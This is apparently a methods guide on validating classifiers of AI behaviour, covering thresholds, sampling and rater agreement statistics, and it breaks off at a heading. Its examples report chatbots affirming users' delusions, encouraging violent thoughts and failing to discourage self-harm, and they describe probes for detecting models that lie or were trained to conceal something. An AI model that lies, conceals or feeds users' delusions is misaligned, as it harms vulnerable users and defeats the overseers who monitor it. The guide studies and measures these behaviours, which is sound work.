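# How to validate classifiers of AI behaviour: rater agreement, repeatability and transfer across platforms

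## What these classifiers do and what a validation study has to show

A behavioural classifier is any procedure that reads an AI system's output, or the activity inside it, and assigns a label or score for some behaviour, such as flattering the user, complying with a harmful request, affirming a delusion or lying. Researchers use classifiers because there are too many transcripts for people to read. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages, and the codebook (the written definition of each behaviour, with rules and examples) covered 28 behaviours. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 themselves.

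The classifier's errors carry over into most of the percentages in a study like that. Validation shows how large those errors are and where they occur. The AI system under study is called the target model. It is easy to confuse with the classifier because both are often language models, sometimes from the same company.

### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest kind of classifier is a keyword rule, which flags any reply containing a phrase from a fixed list. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* while building a benchmark of requests to design toxic proteins, because they needed to know which replies were refusals. Their test set had 200 replies, 94 of them refusals. The rule missed 41 of the 94 because those refusals didn't use any of the listed phrases. Of the replies it did flag, 93.0% were refusals.

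A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained further on labelled examples so that it outputs the label directly. One such model, WildGuard, labels refusals among other things. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched the human consensus on refusals 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. A fine-tuned classifier's ability to recognise a behaviour depends on its training examples. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cautions that off-the-shelf refusal classifiers are trained on generic datasets and may miss the way a particular application declines, so a developer may have to train a new one.

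An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that gets the classification criteria in its prompt. Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge in their chat-log study. For each behaviour, the prompt contained a description, examples, the target message and the three messages before it. The judge had to return a short rationale, quotations from the target message supporting its decision, and a score from 0 to 10. Researchers can change the definition of a behaviour by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. This is convenient, but it also makes it easy to change the judge's error rates without noticing.

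The fourth kind of classifier is a probe, which uses the target model's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small statistical model that learns to predict a label from these activations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute built a probe to detect lying. After the target model has answered, the researchers ask it whether it lied in its last message, and the probe takes as input the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no. The model's stated answer does not determine the label. A probe needs access to the model's internals, and Cooney and colleagues trained a separate one for each target model.

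### Units and thresholds

Studies of the same behaviour label different units of text. The chat-log study labelled single messages. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) labels turns, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. The judge receives three earlier turns as context but rates only the turn that follows them. If that turn has no delusional content, the judge marks its score for confirming delusions "N/A" instead of zero, so the turn does not count towards the average.

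*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) scores one reply at a time, given all the earlier messages in a window of up to 20. But to choose which windows to include, the researchers had a model rate whether the behaviour appeared clearly at least once in each window. Under that rule, a conversation with one bad reply scores about the same as a conversation with ten. A percentage of replies therefore measures something different from a percentage of conversations, even when the behaviour has the same name.

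Judges and probes produce scores, and most studies want a yes or a no. A threshold does the conversion. In *DelusionEval*, if r is the judge's score and τ the cutoff for that behaviour, then

label = 1 if r ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The rate for a target model is the sum of these labels divided by the number of replies scored. Raising the threshold τ usually makes the flags more reliable but misses some true cases. *DelusionEval* took its judge prompt from the chat-log study but set the threshold for "facilitates violence" at 5, where the chat-log study used 9. A reply that scores 6 therefore counts as facilitating violence in *DelusionEval* but not in the chat-log study. Because the threshold is part of the classifier, a classifier whose threshold has changed needs to be validated again.

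Cooney and colleagues set thresholds in two ways. For an LLM judge that read the target model's written reasoning, they picked a cutoff of 8 out of 10 by judgement. For the probes, they chose the score that only 1% of a set of ordinary answers exceeded. The second method depends on the calibration code being right. When they replicated an earlier lie-detection probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. The original paper had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the calibration corrected, it caught 73.2%.

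### Reading the two-by-two table

Researchers measure a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with reference labels, which usually come from several human raters. The comparison fits in a table of four counts. The counts here are from the chat-log study and cover 280 randomly drawn messages, ten for each of the 28 behaviours. The reference label is the majority vote of three raters.

| | Reference label: behaviour present | Reference label: behaviour absent | Total |
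|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the message | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Judge does not flag it | 6 | 225 | 231 |
| Total | 25 | 255 | 280 |

Four rates follow from the counts.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of items with the behaviour that the classifier flags: 19/25, or 0.76. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- **Specificity** is the share of items without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged: 225/255, or 0.88. The remaining 12% are false alarms.
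- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really show the behaviour: 19/49, or 0.39.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of sensitivity and specificity: 0.82.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is 244/280, or 87%. A classifier that never flags anything would score higher, at 91%, because it would be right on all 255 messages without the behaviour. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as a coin toss. Plain accuracy is therefore of very little use for rare behaviours, and readers should be suspicious of a report that gives no other measure.

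The judge's precision was also low. Six in ten of its flags in this random sample were wrong according to the raters' majority vote. The judge rarely flagged messages without the behaviour, but these were ten times as common as messages with it, so even a small error rate produced more false flags than true ones.

All four rates depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a threshold-independent measure of the probability that a randomly chosen item with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen item without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

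### Repeatable and wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if that answer is right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The keyword rule for refusals has the same problem. Every time it is run on the same 200 replies, it returns identical labels and misses the same 41 refusals.

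LLM judges can fail this way as well, and less visibly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on picking the better of two replies. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest among the judges tested for consistency. But when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, so that neither position had the better reply more often, it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Much of its consistency came from preferring that position.

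Poor repeatability limits how valid a classifier can be, although good repeatability doesn't guarantee validity. If a yes/no classifier gives different labels on two runs for 10% of items, one of the two labels must be wrong on each of those items, so the error rate averaged over the two runs is at least 5%.

### Three questions, and what counts as elsewhere

A validation study has to establish whether informed people agree on the label, whether the classifier gives the same label when rerun on the same input, and whether its error rates hold on other platforms.

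A validation study first has to show that human raters agree, because the reference labels depend on their agreement. In the chat-log study, three raters who knew the codebook well labelled 20 messages for whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion. They were unanimous on 14, and the reference label for each of the other six is a two-to-one vote. Studies usually summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa or a related statistic, which corrects for the matches expected by chance. If people who know the definition cannot apply it consistently, the classifier's measured errors mostly reflect how the raters happened to vote.

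Repeatability is a particular concern for LLM judges. In both of their studies, Moore and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 1, which means the model chooses its words partly at random. Scoring the same messages again could therefore move some scores across the cutoff.

Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another, as tests of lie detectors show. Cooney and colleagues tested their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on models prompted to lie, and then on models they had trained to conceal something. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance, while AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores still carried some information about lying, but the threshold was no longer useful, which the first test alone could not have shown.

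A platform is the setting a transcript comes from. It consists of the target model, the product or interface through which people reach it, the hidden instructions and tools that the product adds, and the users. A change in any of these makes a new platform, so the same model counts as two platforms if some people use it through a consumer app and others through a bare programming interface.

Transcripts often leave out the hidden part of a conversation, which makes it easy to forget. ChatGPT's exported logs mark some entries, typically system, tool or context messages, as hidden from the conversation. Moore and colleagues point out that these entries can influence the visible reply even though the user never sees them. The researchers omitted them from their analysis, so their judge labelled some replies without part of the input that had shaped them.

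An AI's behaviour can depend on how long a conversation runs as well as on what the user writes. The longest conversation in the chat logs ran to 5,067 messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of conversations where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test set of short exchanges would miss that increase and leave the classifier untested on long conversations.

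### An invented detector

Real validation data are small and messy, so a made-up case is better for following the arithmetic. Imagine a detector of chatbot replies that affirm a user's delusional belief. It has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the true prevalence of such replies, meaning the share of all replies that really do affirm a delusion, is 2%. The detector is invented and so are all three numbers. In 10,000 replies it would produce these counts:

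| | Reply affirms a delusion | Reply does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Detector does not flag it | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector's balanced accuracy is 0.925, which would please most researchers, but only 180 of the 670 replies it flags are true positives, a precision of 27%. It flags 6.7% of replies when the true figure is 2%, so publishing the raw count would overstate the problem more than threefold. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates.

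*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.82 and a precision of 0.75 for an LLM judge that labels whether a chatbot's message endorses a delusion. Those figures match the chat-log study's results for the same behaviour, which came from a test on 20 messages, so both papers are probably reporting the same test. Only 11 of the 20 messages showed the behaviour by majority vote, so one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity from 0.82 to 0.73.

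The same detector's precision also changes with the setting. In the chat logs of people who had come to harm, the judge flagged an average of 29% of each person's chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion. If the invented detector were used on a platform where the true prevalence is 30%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would rise from 27% to 89%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. The median conversation in those logs had 14 messages, or roughly seven replies. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per reply and errors are independent, about 30% of seven-reply conversations in which the chatbot never affirmed a delusion would contain at least one flag.

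## Defining the behaviour and choosing what to label

A validation study starts with the codebook, because the raters and the classifier both work from it. Given only the label "affirms a delusion", a rater can't tell whether to apply it when a chatbot plays along with a piece of fiction or repeats a user's claim without comment. Researchers have to settle such cases in the codebook before anyone starts labelling.

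### Writing the codebook

In the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, each entry states whether it applies to user or chatbot messages, describes what counts and what doesn't, and gives up to 12 examples of messages that fit or don't fit, often with the reason. The entry for suicidal thoughts covers only explicit statements of present or future intent. It excludes past intent and figures of speech such as "I died laughing", and its example of a message that doesn't fit is a song lyric. The entries also exclude text that isn't between the user and the chatbot, so a love poem that the chatbot addresses to the user counts as romantic interest, but one that it drafts for the user to send to someone else doesn't.

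Exclusions and negative examples are especially useful for an LLM judge. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) adapted a codebook written for people by tightening its definitions and adding boundary clauses and negative examples to reduce near misses.

People who develop a codebook together settle many cases in conversation and never write the answers down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits into categories such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement measure on which 1 is perfect. Independent coders working from the published text reached about 0.43. An LLM judge also has only the text. The people who wrote a codebook cannot easily tell whether it is complete, so it is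 better to have an outsider apply it to a few dozen items and see where they get stuck.

### How much of the conversation to show

Short messages often depend on earlier ones for their meaning. "I'll do it tonight" could refer to suicide or to a chore, so the team has to decide how many earlier messages the raters see. Moore and colleagues showed their raters the same three preceding messages as the judge, and told the judge to use them only to clarify the target message. In *Lost in Delusion*, two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated user messages without the surrounding conversation. That was reasonable because they were checking that each message on its own expressed the intended distress and delusional content.

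The raters and the classifier should have the same window, whichever one is chosen. Otherwise their labels may differ only because one was given text that the other wasn't.

A window of messages can be too short even when the raters and the judge see the same one. Three messages may not be enough to show that a user is writing a novel, and Moore and colleagues report that they needed many rounds of revision to get their judge to tell roleplay from sincere statements. If the raters and the judge both miss the roleplay, they will agree on the wrong label, and the error won't appear in the validation figures. A simple check is to give raters the full conversation for some items and count how many labels change.

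### Piloting and revising

In a pilot, raters and the classifier label the same small batch, and the team reads the disagreements. Tai and Li sort each disagreement by its cause. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the classifier made a mistake. If it clearly supports the classifier's label, the reference label is wrong. If the rule is vague or contradicts itself, the team can reword it. If the codebook has no rule for the case, rewording won't help, and the team has to decide what it wants to measure.

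Tai and Li read five to ten documents for each pattern of errors and revise the codebook only if the same flaw turns up in most of them. This keeps the team from adding a clause for every odd item.

Moore and colleagues published a review of some of the disagreements among their judge and raters, which had various causes. The judge and one rater labelled a message pleading with a user to put down a knife as discouraging violence against others, although it seems to be about self-harm. In another case, the judge labelled the chatbot as having summarised the user's question and all three raters disagreed, but the researchers concluded that the judge may have been right.

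Teams can also look for weak spots before they have any human labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six language models apply an early codebook to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. They measured disagreement on each utterance as

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when every model picks a different label. Experts labelled a selection of high-disagreement utterances and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the codebook using those explanations. Models that followed the new codebook matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had revised over six months. The method has a blind spot, since models that all misread a rule in the same way will agree with each other.

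*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends refining the codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. Those that remain probably come from real differences of judgement or from texts that don't contain enough information to decide on a label.

### Freezing the classifier and drawing fresh items

After the last revision, the team freezes the codebook, prompt, model, context window and cutoff, and draws unused items for validation. It can't reuse the pilot items because it has already fitted the classifier to them. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a prompt on the same 50 items, and each version would label 80% of items correctly in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average by luck, then about 80% on new items. Real prompt versions tend to make overlapping errors, which reduces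 this effect but doesn't remove it. Choosing a threshold on the validation items inflates the result in the same way. Using those items as examples in the prompt is worse, because the prompt then contains their correct labels.

Keeping the data for tuning a judge separate from the data for validating it is standard in machine learning, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, finds that this is rare in LLM-judge systems. Tai and Li did keep them separate when revising a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. They diagnosed errors on 573 news reports, tested the revisions on 1,045 others, and didn't let the test results influence the codebook's wording. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, also recommend that researchers set their target for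 agreement in advance, so that they know when to stop revising.

A smaller project can measure agreement only on items it did not see while developing its codebook. *Between the Commits* (2026), which classified instructions to a coding AI, removed the 166 seen during codebook work and calculated agreement on the other 512. The kappa was 0.808, but the raters were language models, so this doesn't show that people would agree.

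Pilot and validation items should be split by conversation, or better by user, because neighbouring messages resemble each other, which makes one half of a conversation an easier test for a judge tuned on the other half. If the validation result is disappointing and the team revises again, those validation items become pilot items, so it helps to set aside a second validation batch at the start.

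Changing a classifier's judge model or the context it sees also counts as a revision. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.1 as the judge and showed it all the earlier messages in each excerpt instead of three. In the main text they quote the kappa of 0.566 from the chat-log study. Their appendix has a better comparison, which uses labelled messages from the earlier work and covers only the 16 behaviours in the benchmark. Kappa was 0.562 for Gemini and 0.509 for GPT-5.1.

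### Random, flagged and stratified samples

The way a team draws its validation items determines which error rates it can estimate.

| Sample | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | Yes | Yes, but needs many items if the behaviour is rare | Yes | Yes, but few flags if the behaviour is rare |
| Only items the classifier flagged | No | No | No | Yes |
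| Stratified, weighted back | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose items to label, and it needs no correction. But it wastes rater time when the behaviour is rare. At 2% prevalence, raters read on average 49 items without the behaviour for every one that shows it.

Labelling only flagged items takes little work and finds many true cases. Moore and colleagues did this for their two most sensitive codes. Two of them read every message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and upheld 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). Those percentages measure the judge's precision. They don't measure how many suicidal messages it missed, because missed messages are not among the flagged ones, so the true number in the logs could be 70 or several hundred.

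A stratified sample gets around this by dividing the items into groups, usually by the classifier's score, and labelling a random selection from each. The team can take more from the groups where true cases are common, and then correct for having done so. If a group contains N items and raters label n of them, each labelled item stands for w = N/n items in the original stream. With t for the number of true cases that raters find in a group,

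sensitivity = (sum of w × t over the flagged groups) / (sum of w × t over all groups).

The invented detector from the previous section flagged 670 of 10,000 replies. Suppose raters label 200 of those and 600 of the other 9,330, and find 54 true cases in the first sample and one in the second. The weights are 670/200 = 3.35 and 9,330/600 = 15.55. The detector caught about 54 × 3.35 = 181 true cases and missed about 16, which gives a sensitivity of 92%. Without the weights, the sensitivity would be 54/55, or 98%.

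The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single missed case can change it substantially. It would have been 100% if the raters had found no missed cases and 85% if they had found two. Splitting the unflagged items into finer score bands helps, because most misses tend to score just under the threshold and raters can concentrate there. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated this for a model that identifies paragraphs about wages. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and weighting the results by band size reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014, and that of the precision estimate from 0.045 to 0.036.

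The lowest band is still a problem because it usually holds most of the stream, so a single true case found there can swing the whole estimate. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which tested image classifiers, left out the weights partly for this reason. Its results are useful for comparing classifiers on the same images, but they aren't error rates for the original stream.

A better response is to label more items from the large band. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of a stratified accuracy estimate as Σ W_k² V_k, where W_k is band k's share of the stream and V_k is the variance of the estimate within that band. A band with 90% of the items therefore contributes 81 times as much to the overall variance as one with 10%, if V_k is the same for both. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly proposes allocating more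 human ratings to the kinds of item where the LLM's score poorly predicts the human score.

A bad score for stratifying only makes the estimate less precise, as long as raters label a random selection from every band. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend stratifying to estimate what share of rule-breaking posts a social media platform catches. They also note that anyone who already has a sound estimate of prevalence can instead divide the number of true cases caught by the total number of items times the prevalence. For the invented detector, that is 180/(10,000 × 0.02), or 90%.

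### How many items to label

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of true cases in the sample. To get 50 of them at 2% prevalence, raters have to label about 50/0.02 = 2,500 random items. If the classifier catches 45 of the 50, its estimated sensitivity is 90%. The Wilson formula, which works better than the textbook one for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, gives a 95% interval of

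(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96. The result is roughly 79% to 96%. After reading 2,500 items, the team still can't say whether the classifier misses one case in five or one in twenty-five.

Narrowing the interval to about five points either side takes around 140 true cases, or 7,000 random items. The number of true cases also varies by chance, and 2,500 items could easily contain 40 or 60. A team that wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 50 should plan for about 3,100 items. Specificity takes far fewer items to estimate, because most items don't show the behaviour. The same 2,500 include about 2,450 without it, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within one point.

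These calculations assume that the items are independent. Fifty true cases from three long conversations give far less information than fifty from fifty users, because a classifier that makes an error on one user's style will make the same error repeatedly.

### The chat-log study as a worked case

Moore and colleagues collected logs through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions, which left the 19 users and their 4,761 conversations. Any prevalence figure from the study therefore describes people who had already come to harm.

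Five members of the team read samples of the logs and three logs in full, then drew up a list of candidate behaviours. A psychiatrist on the team guided them, and they also used clinical sources such as psychiatric rating scales. The list began with 53 behaviours, which the study calls codes, and ended with 28. Over three rounds, the researchers and a language model labelled the same messages, and the researchers revised the codebook where the two disagreed. The model then scored the full logs. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match. The cutoff was nine for the eight codes about harm and four others, to reduce false flags.

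To validate the judge, the researchers drew, for each code, ten messages that it had flagged and ten random messages, 560 in total. Three raters from a pool of seven labelled each message without seeing the judge's answer. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two raters, was 0.613 among the humans. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.566, and the judge matched the majority on 77.9% of messages.

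The results for single codes in the appendix vary far more than these averages suggest.

| Code | Kappa among raters | Kappa, judge and majority | Judge's flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its sentience | 0.79 | 0.89 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.88 | 0.30 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its ability | 0.38 | 0.25 | 5 of 14 |
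| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1 of 6 |
| Chatbot reports that others admire the user | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | −0.07 | undefined | no flags |

The raters agreed with each other on facilitating violence but the judge was wrong, so the prompt or the model needs improving. One of the study's most striking findings, that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, relies on this code. The researchers had checked the users' violent messages by hand, but not the chatbots' replies. The raters barely agreed with each other on platonic affinity, which a better model wouldn't fix.

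The raters had all co-written the paper and knew the codebook well, so their agreement is probably the most that outsiders would reach with the same text. The difference can be large, as in Tai and Li's example, where agreement dropped from 0.78 to 0.43.

Half the messages in the sample were ones the judge had already flagged, and the other half were chosen at random. The headline figures were calculated from both halves combined, without weights. In the combined sample, the judge caught 183 of 191 true cases, a sensitivity of 96%. In the random half, its sensitivity was only 76% (95% interval about 57% to 89%).

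The effect is clearest for a single code, chatbot messages that endorse a delusion, which has a reported sensitivity of 82%. In the sample, nine of the 12 messages that the judge flagged were true cases, as were two of the eight it didn't flag. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports that the judge flagged 59,822 chatbot messages in the full logs and left 149,704 unflagged. Weighting the sample to those totals gives about 44,900 true cases caught and 37,400 missed, a sensitivity of 55%. The estimate of misses comes from only eight messages, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 81%.

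Twenty messages per code is very few, only five more than the minimum of 15 human labels that Arawjo's statistics package, evalstats, needs to report any results. Two of the 19 users also account for 189,174 of the 391,562 messages, so a simple random draw would take nearly half its items from them.

The counts also suggest that the researchers raised some cutoffs after drawing the sample. Of the 280 messages they selected because the judge had flagged them, 30 fall below the final cutoffs. The only codes with fewer than ten flagged messages left are the four outside the harm group with a cutoff of nine. Moore and colleagues write in *DelusionEval* that the cutoffs were chosen to maximise precision on a set of human-labelled messages. If that set was the same 560 messages, the agreement figures are partly a result of tuning the classifier on its test data.

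For the code "dismissing counterevidence", the human majority found no true case among the 20 validation messages. The judge also flagged none of them at the final cutoff, so its accuracy was 100%. At the same cutoff, it flagged 6,145 messages in the full logs, none of which were in the validation sample. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages for human review, but the validation data for this code don't support even broad statistics.

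## Measuring whether human raters agree

The same labels can score well on one agreement measure and badly on another, so it helps to know how each one works. In the chat-log study, pairs of raters agreed 87% of the time on the code "dismisses counterevidence", but its kappa was −0.07. The three raters disagreed on only four of the 20 messages, and in each case one rater said yes and the other two said no.

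### The coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that two raters who say "no" to almost everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the text. With three or more raters, a study can report the share of items on which everyone agrees or the share of rater pairs that agree. The share of pairs is higher whenever votes split two to one, because one of the three pairs still agrees.

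Cohen's kappa is for two raters and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own overall rates. If two raters say yes to shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

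Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to three or more raters. Here p_o is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over items, and p_e = Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of all labels that fall in category c. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items.

Weighted kappa is for two raters using an ordered scale, where a 1 against a 2 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5:

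κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij.

Here, o_ij is the share of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty, usually the size of the difference between i and j or its square.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these measures:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average distance between two labels on the same item and D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses a distance that suits the labels. For categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numbers it is usually the squared difference. Raters who can assign several codes to one text need a distance between sets. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people labelling persuasion techniques, used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of codes the raters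 share divided by the number that either of them used.

For yes/no labels with none missing, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that α = κ + (1 − κ)/NR for N items and R raters. With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001. Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic that measures internal consistency. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) rejected it for checking essay raters because it doesn't show whether they gave the same essay the same score.

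Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

p_e = Σ π_c(1 − π_c) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of categories and π_c is the average share of labels in category c. For yes/no labels this is 2π(1 − π), which can't exceed 0.5. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numeric scores. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, use two versions of it:

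ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE)

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n).

With k raters and n items, an analysis of variance gives the mean squares for items (MSR), raters (MSC) and residual error (MSE). ICC(C,1) measures whether raters rank the items consistently, and ICC(A,1) measures whether they give the items the same scores.

The "1" means that the figure describes a single rater. Averaging several raters' scores gives a more reliable score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human raters of AI-written responses had an ICC of only 0.49 to 0.55. The average of three such raters would reach 0.74 to 0.78. It helps to check whether a paper reports the reliability of a single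 rater or of an average.

### Choosing one

The choice depends on the type of label, the number of raters and whether any labels are missing.

| Labels | Two raters, no gaps | Three or more raters, no gaps | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) |
| Ordered scale | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) |
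| Numeric scores | ICC | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha (interval) |

A team that wants to use one agreement statistic throughout can use Krippendorff's alpha, provided it picks a distance function that suits each rating scale. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on 55.8% of items, and many of their splits were between 1 and 2. Ordinal alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa was lower because it treats all disagreements as equally large.

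Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, but the missing labels can still bias it. If raters skip the items they find hard, the remaining labels come from easier items and agreement looks better than it is. A "can't tell" option creates the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that dropping those answers, counting them as "no" and keeping them as a third category measure three different things. Whichever method the team chooses, it should report the number of "can't tell" answers.

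### Why a correlation is not agreement

Suppose one rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Their scores have a correlation of 1, yet they never give a reply the same score. If raters flag replies they score 3 or higher, the first would flag one reply and the second would flag all three. ICC(C,1) is also 1, while ICC(A,1) is 0.33.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' scores with human experts' scores for the relevance of legal search results, on a scale from 1 to 4. LLaMA2-70B gave the same score as the humans on only 26% of items, and its kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. But its rank correlation with them was 0.68, close to the 0.73 of GPT-4o, which matched the humans on 56% of items. LLaMA2-70B ordered the documents reasonably well but used the scale differently from the humans. That might be fine for ranking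 search results, but it would be a serious problem for any label that depends on a cutoff.

Averaging scores before comparing raters can also hide disagreement. Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC. A high ICC therefore means raters agree on which chatbot is better overall, but they could still disagree about many individual replies.

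With yes/no labels, correlation and agreement are much closer. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal on such data, so reporting all three adds nothing to reporting one. They also show that kappa equals this shared value when both raters say yes equally often. Otherwise kappa is lower.

### The rare-behaviour problem

Agreement measures diverge most when a behaviour is rare, as most harmful behaviours are. For example, two raters, A and B, might each label two samples of 100 replies, one in which the behaviour is common and one in which it is rare.

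| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Only A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on yes | 90% | 50% |
| Agreement on no | 90% | 94% |

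For the rare behaviour, each rater labels 10% of replies yes, so kappa's chance term is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Agreement on yes is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of replies both raters label yes, and b and c are the numbers that only the first or only the second rater labels yes. Here that is 10/20, or 50%.

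Agreement statistics can conflict just as much on real data. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 test questions yes or no and were unanimous on 84%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, but AC1 was 0.88.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can be low even when raters usually give the same score. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared two AI raters of discussion messages and found a low ICC on some scales despite high exact agreement. Nearly every message had the same score on those scales, so the few disagreements made up a large share of the variation in scores.

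### Which figure misleads

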